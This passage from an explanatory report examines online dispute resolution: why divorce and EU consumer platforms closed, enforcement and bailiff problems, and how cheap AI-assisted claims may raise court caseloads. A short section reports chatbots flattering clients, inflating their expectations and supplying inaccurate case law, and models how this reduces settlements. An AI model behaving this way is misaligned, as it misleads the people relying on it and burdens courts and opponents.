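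The divorce platform closed in 2017 because, despite its good design, too few couples used it to cover its costs. Both partners had to agree to use it, which is hard for people who are separating, and each additional divorce still required professionals' time for legal checks. The company Justice42 later took up the idea with a new Dutch divorce service.

The European Union's platform for consumer disputes had a much larger potential market. It passed a shopper's complaint to the trader, and if both sides agreed on a dispute resolution body, it sent the case there. Online traders had to link to the platform from their websites, but most could ignore the complaints. Traders accepted only about 2% of requests, so about 200 cases a year reached a dispute resolution body across the EU. The EU abolished the platform by regulation, on the grounds that such low use did not justify the cost to the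 Commission and to businesses. The platform closed on 20 July 2025.

An AI mediator would have made little difference to either platform. The EU's platform could accept any number of complaints, but it could not make traders reply.

### Getting the money

eBay had power over sellers' payments and reputations, which gave sellers a reason to reply and let buyers collect without going to court. Public services usually lack that power.

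Weak enforcement can discourage settlement. In New Mexico, some creditors told the courts that they did not want to negotiate online because they expected debtors to break any agreement. The creditors would then have to return to court for a judgment, because they need one to take money from wages or seize property and the online programme could not issue one. For them, a default judgment was quicker and worth more than a payment plan.

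The CRT removes part of this problem by turning an agreement into an order that a court can enforce. Its users still complain that it does not collect the money itself, which the CRT regards as outside its control.

In England, collecting money owed can require a bailiff, and HMCTS has struggled to recruit and keep them. It has raised their pay and given them body-worn cameras and alarms for when they work alone, and fewer have left since April 2025. Bailiffs visit homes in person, so settling or deciding more disputes online can increase their workload. Affordable payment plans would reduce it.

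A better approach is to secure the money before a dispute begins. If a neutral body held the tenant's $600 deposit from the start of the tenancy, it could pay out the agreed sum the same day, and a landlord who ignored the tenant's claim would risk losing the money. The same could work for online purchases and card payments, but not for old debts, where the money has already gone. Debts make up a large share of the cases that courts most want to clear.

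### When claiming gets cheaper

Even if AI helped a service resolve disputes faster, it could also lead people to file more of them. Garfield AI is an English law firm that uses an AI litigation assistant to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. It charges as little as £2 for a letter demanding payment and £50 to file a claim. A claimant who pays £52 for both and has a 60% chance of winning would gain on average from any claim above about £87, before court fees.

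The firm's first court win, reported in June 2026, was for Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant whose client had not paid her £7,000. The judge awarded her the full sum and dismissed the client's counterclaim, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. She paid about £400 in legal fees. The AI drafted the court papers and witness statements, and a human barrister argued the case, according to PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court*.

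This is a clear gain for access to justice, since many freelancers write off debts of this size. But AI made the case cheaper only for her, not for the court or the other side. The hearing lasted three hours, about four times the average for a small claim in the English paper pilot's comparison, and the other side paid for a solicitor and a barrister.

Sellers (2026), in *She skipped the lawyer, used AI, and won her case. Now what?*, expects disputes that once went unresolved to reach the courts. Sellers also argues that companies have delayed paying freelancers because they knew suing cost too much, and that they are losing this advantage. If so, some companies will pay on time, and disputes could become less frequent. It is unclear whether cheaper claims lead mainly to more hearings or to prompter payment, and one case cannot settle the question.

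English county courts received a record 571,250 claims in April to June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier, though AI may have had nothing to do with it. The Ministry of Justice thinks claims over parking on private land drove the rise. Claims under £500 rose by 21%. Most claims never reach a mediator. In the last quarter of 2025, the ministry recorded 454,000 county court claims, 65,000 defences and 13,000 trials.

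Growth in defended claims could quickly offset the hearings that mediation saves. Suppose mediation settles 30 of every 100 disputes and each settlement saves a hearing. Judges then have 70 to decide, and their workload returns to 100 once disputes have grown by 43%. At 21% growth a year, that would take less than two years.

AI can also make each dispute harder to close. Lawyers told Law360 that chatbots raise clients' expectations, give them inaccurate or irrelevant case law, and lead them to question their lawyers' advice more often. In a tribunal where people have no lawyers, staff usually have to check each case a party cites. In the flattery model, preparing with an AI makes each side hold out for $50 more. This reduces the share of disputes where a deal is possible from 50% to 40.5%, so the number that need a decision rises by 19%.

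Faster service can also attract more claims. Someone who expects to wait nine months may drop a $600 claim that they would pursue if it took six weeks. If an AI mediator shortened the wait at the CRT, some of these people would file, and the queue would grow again. A tribunal that closed 12,000 disputes a year instead of 7,000 could therefore help many more people even if its queue stayed as long as before.
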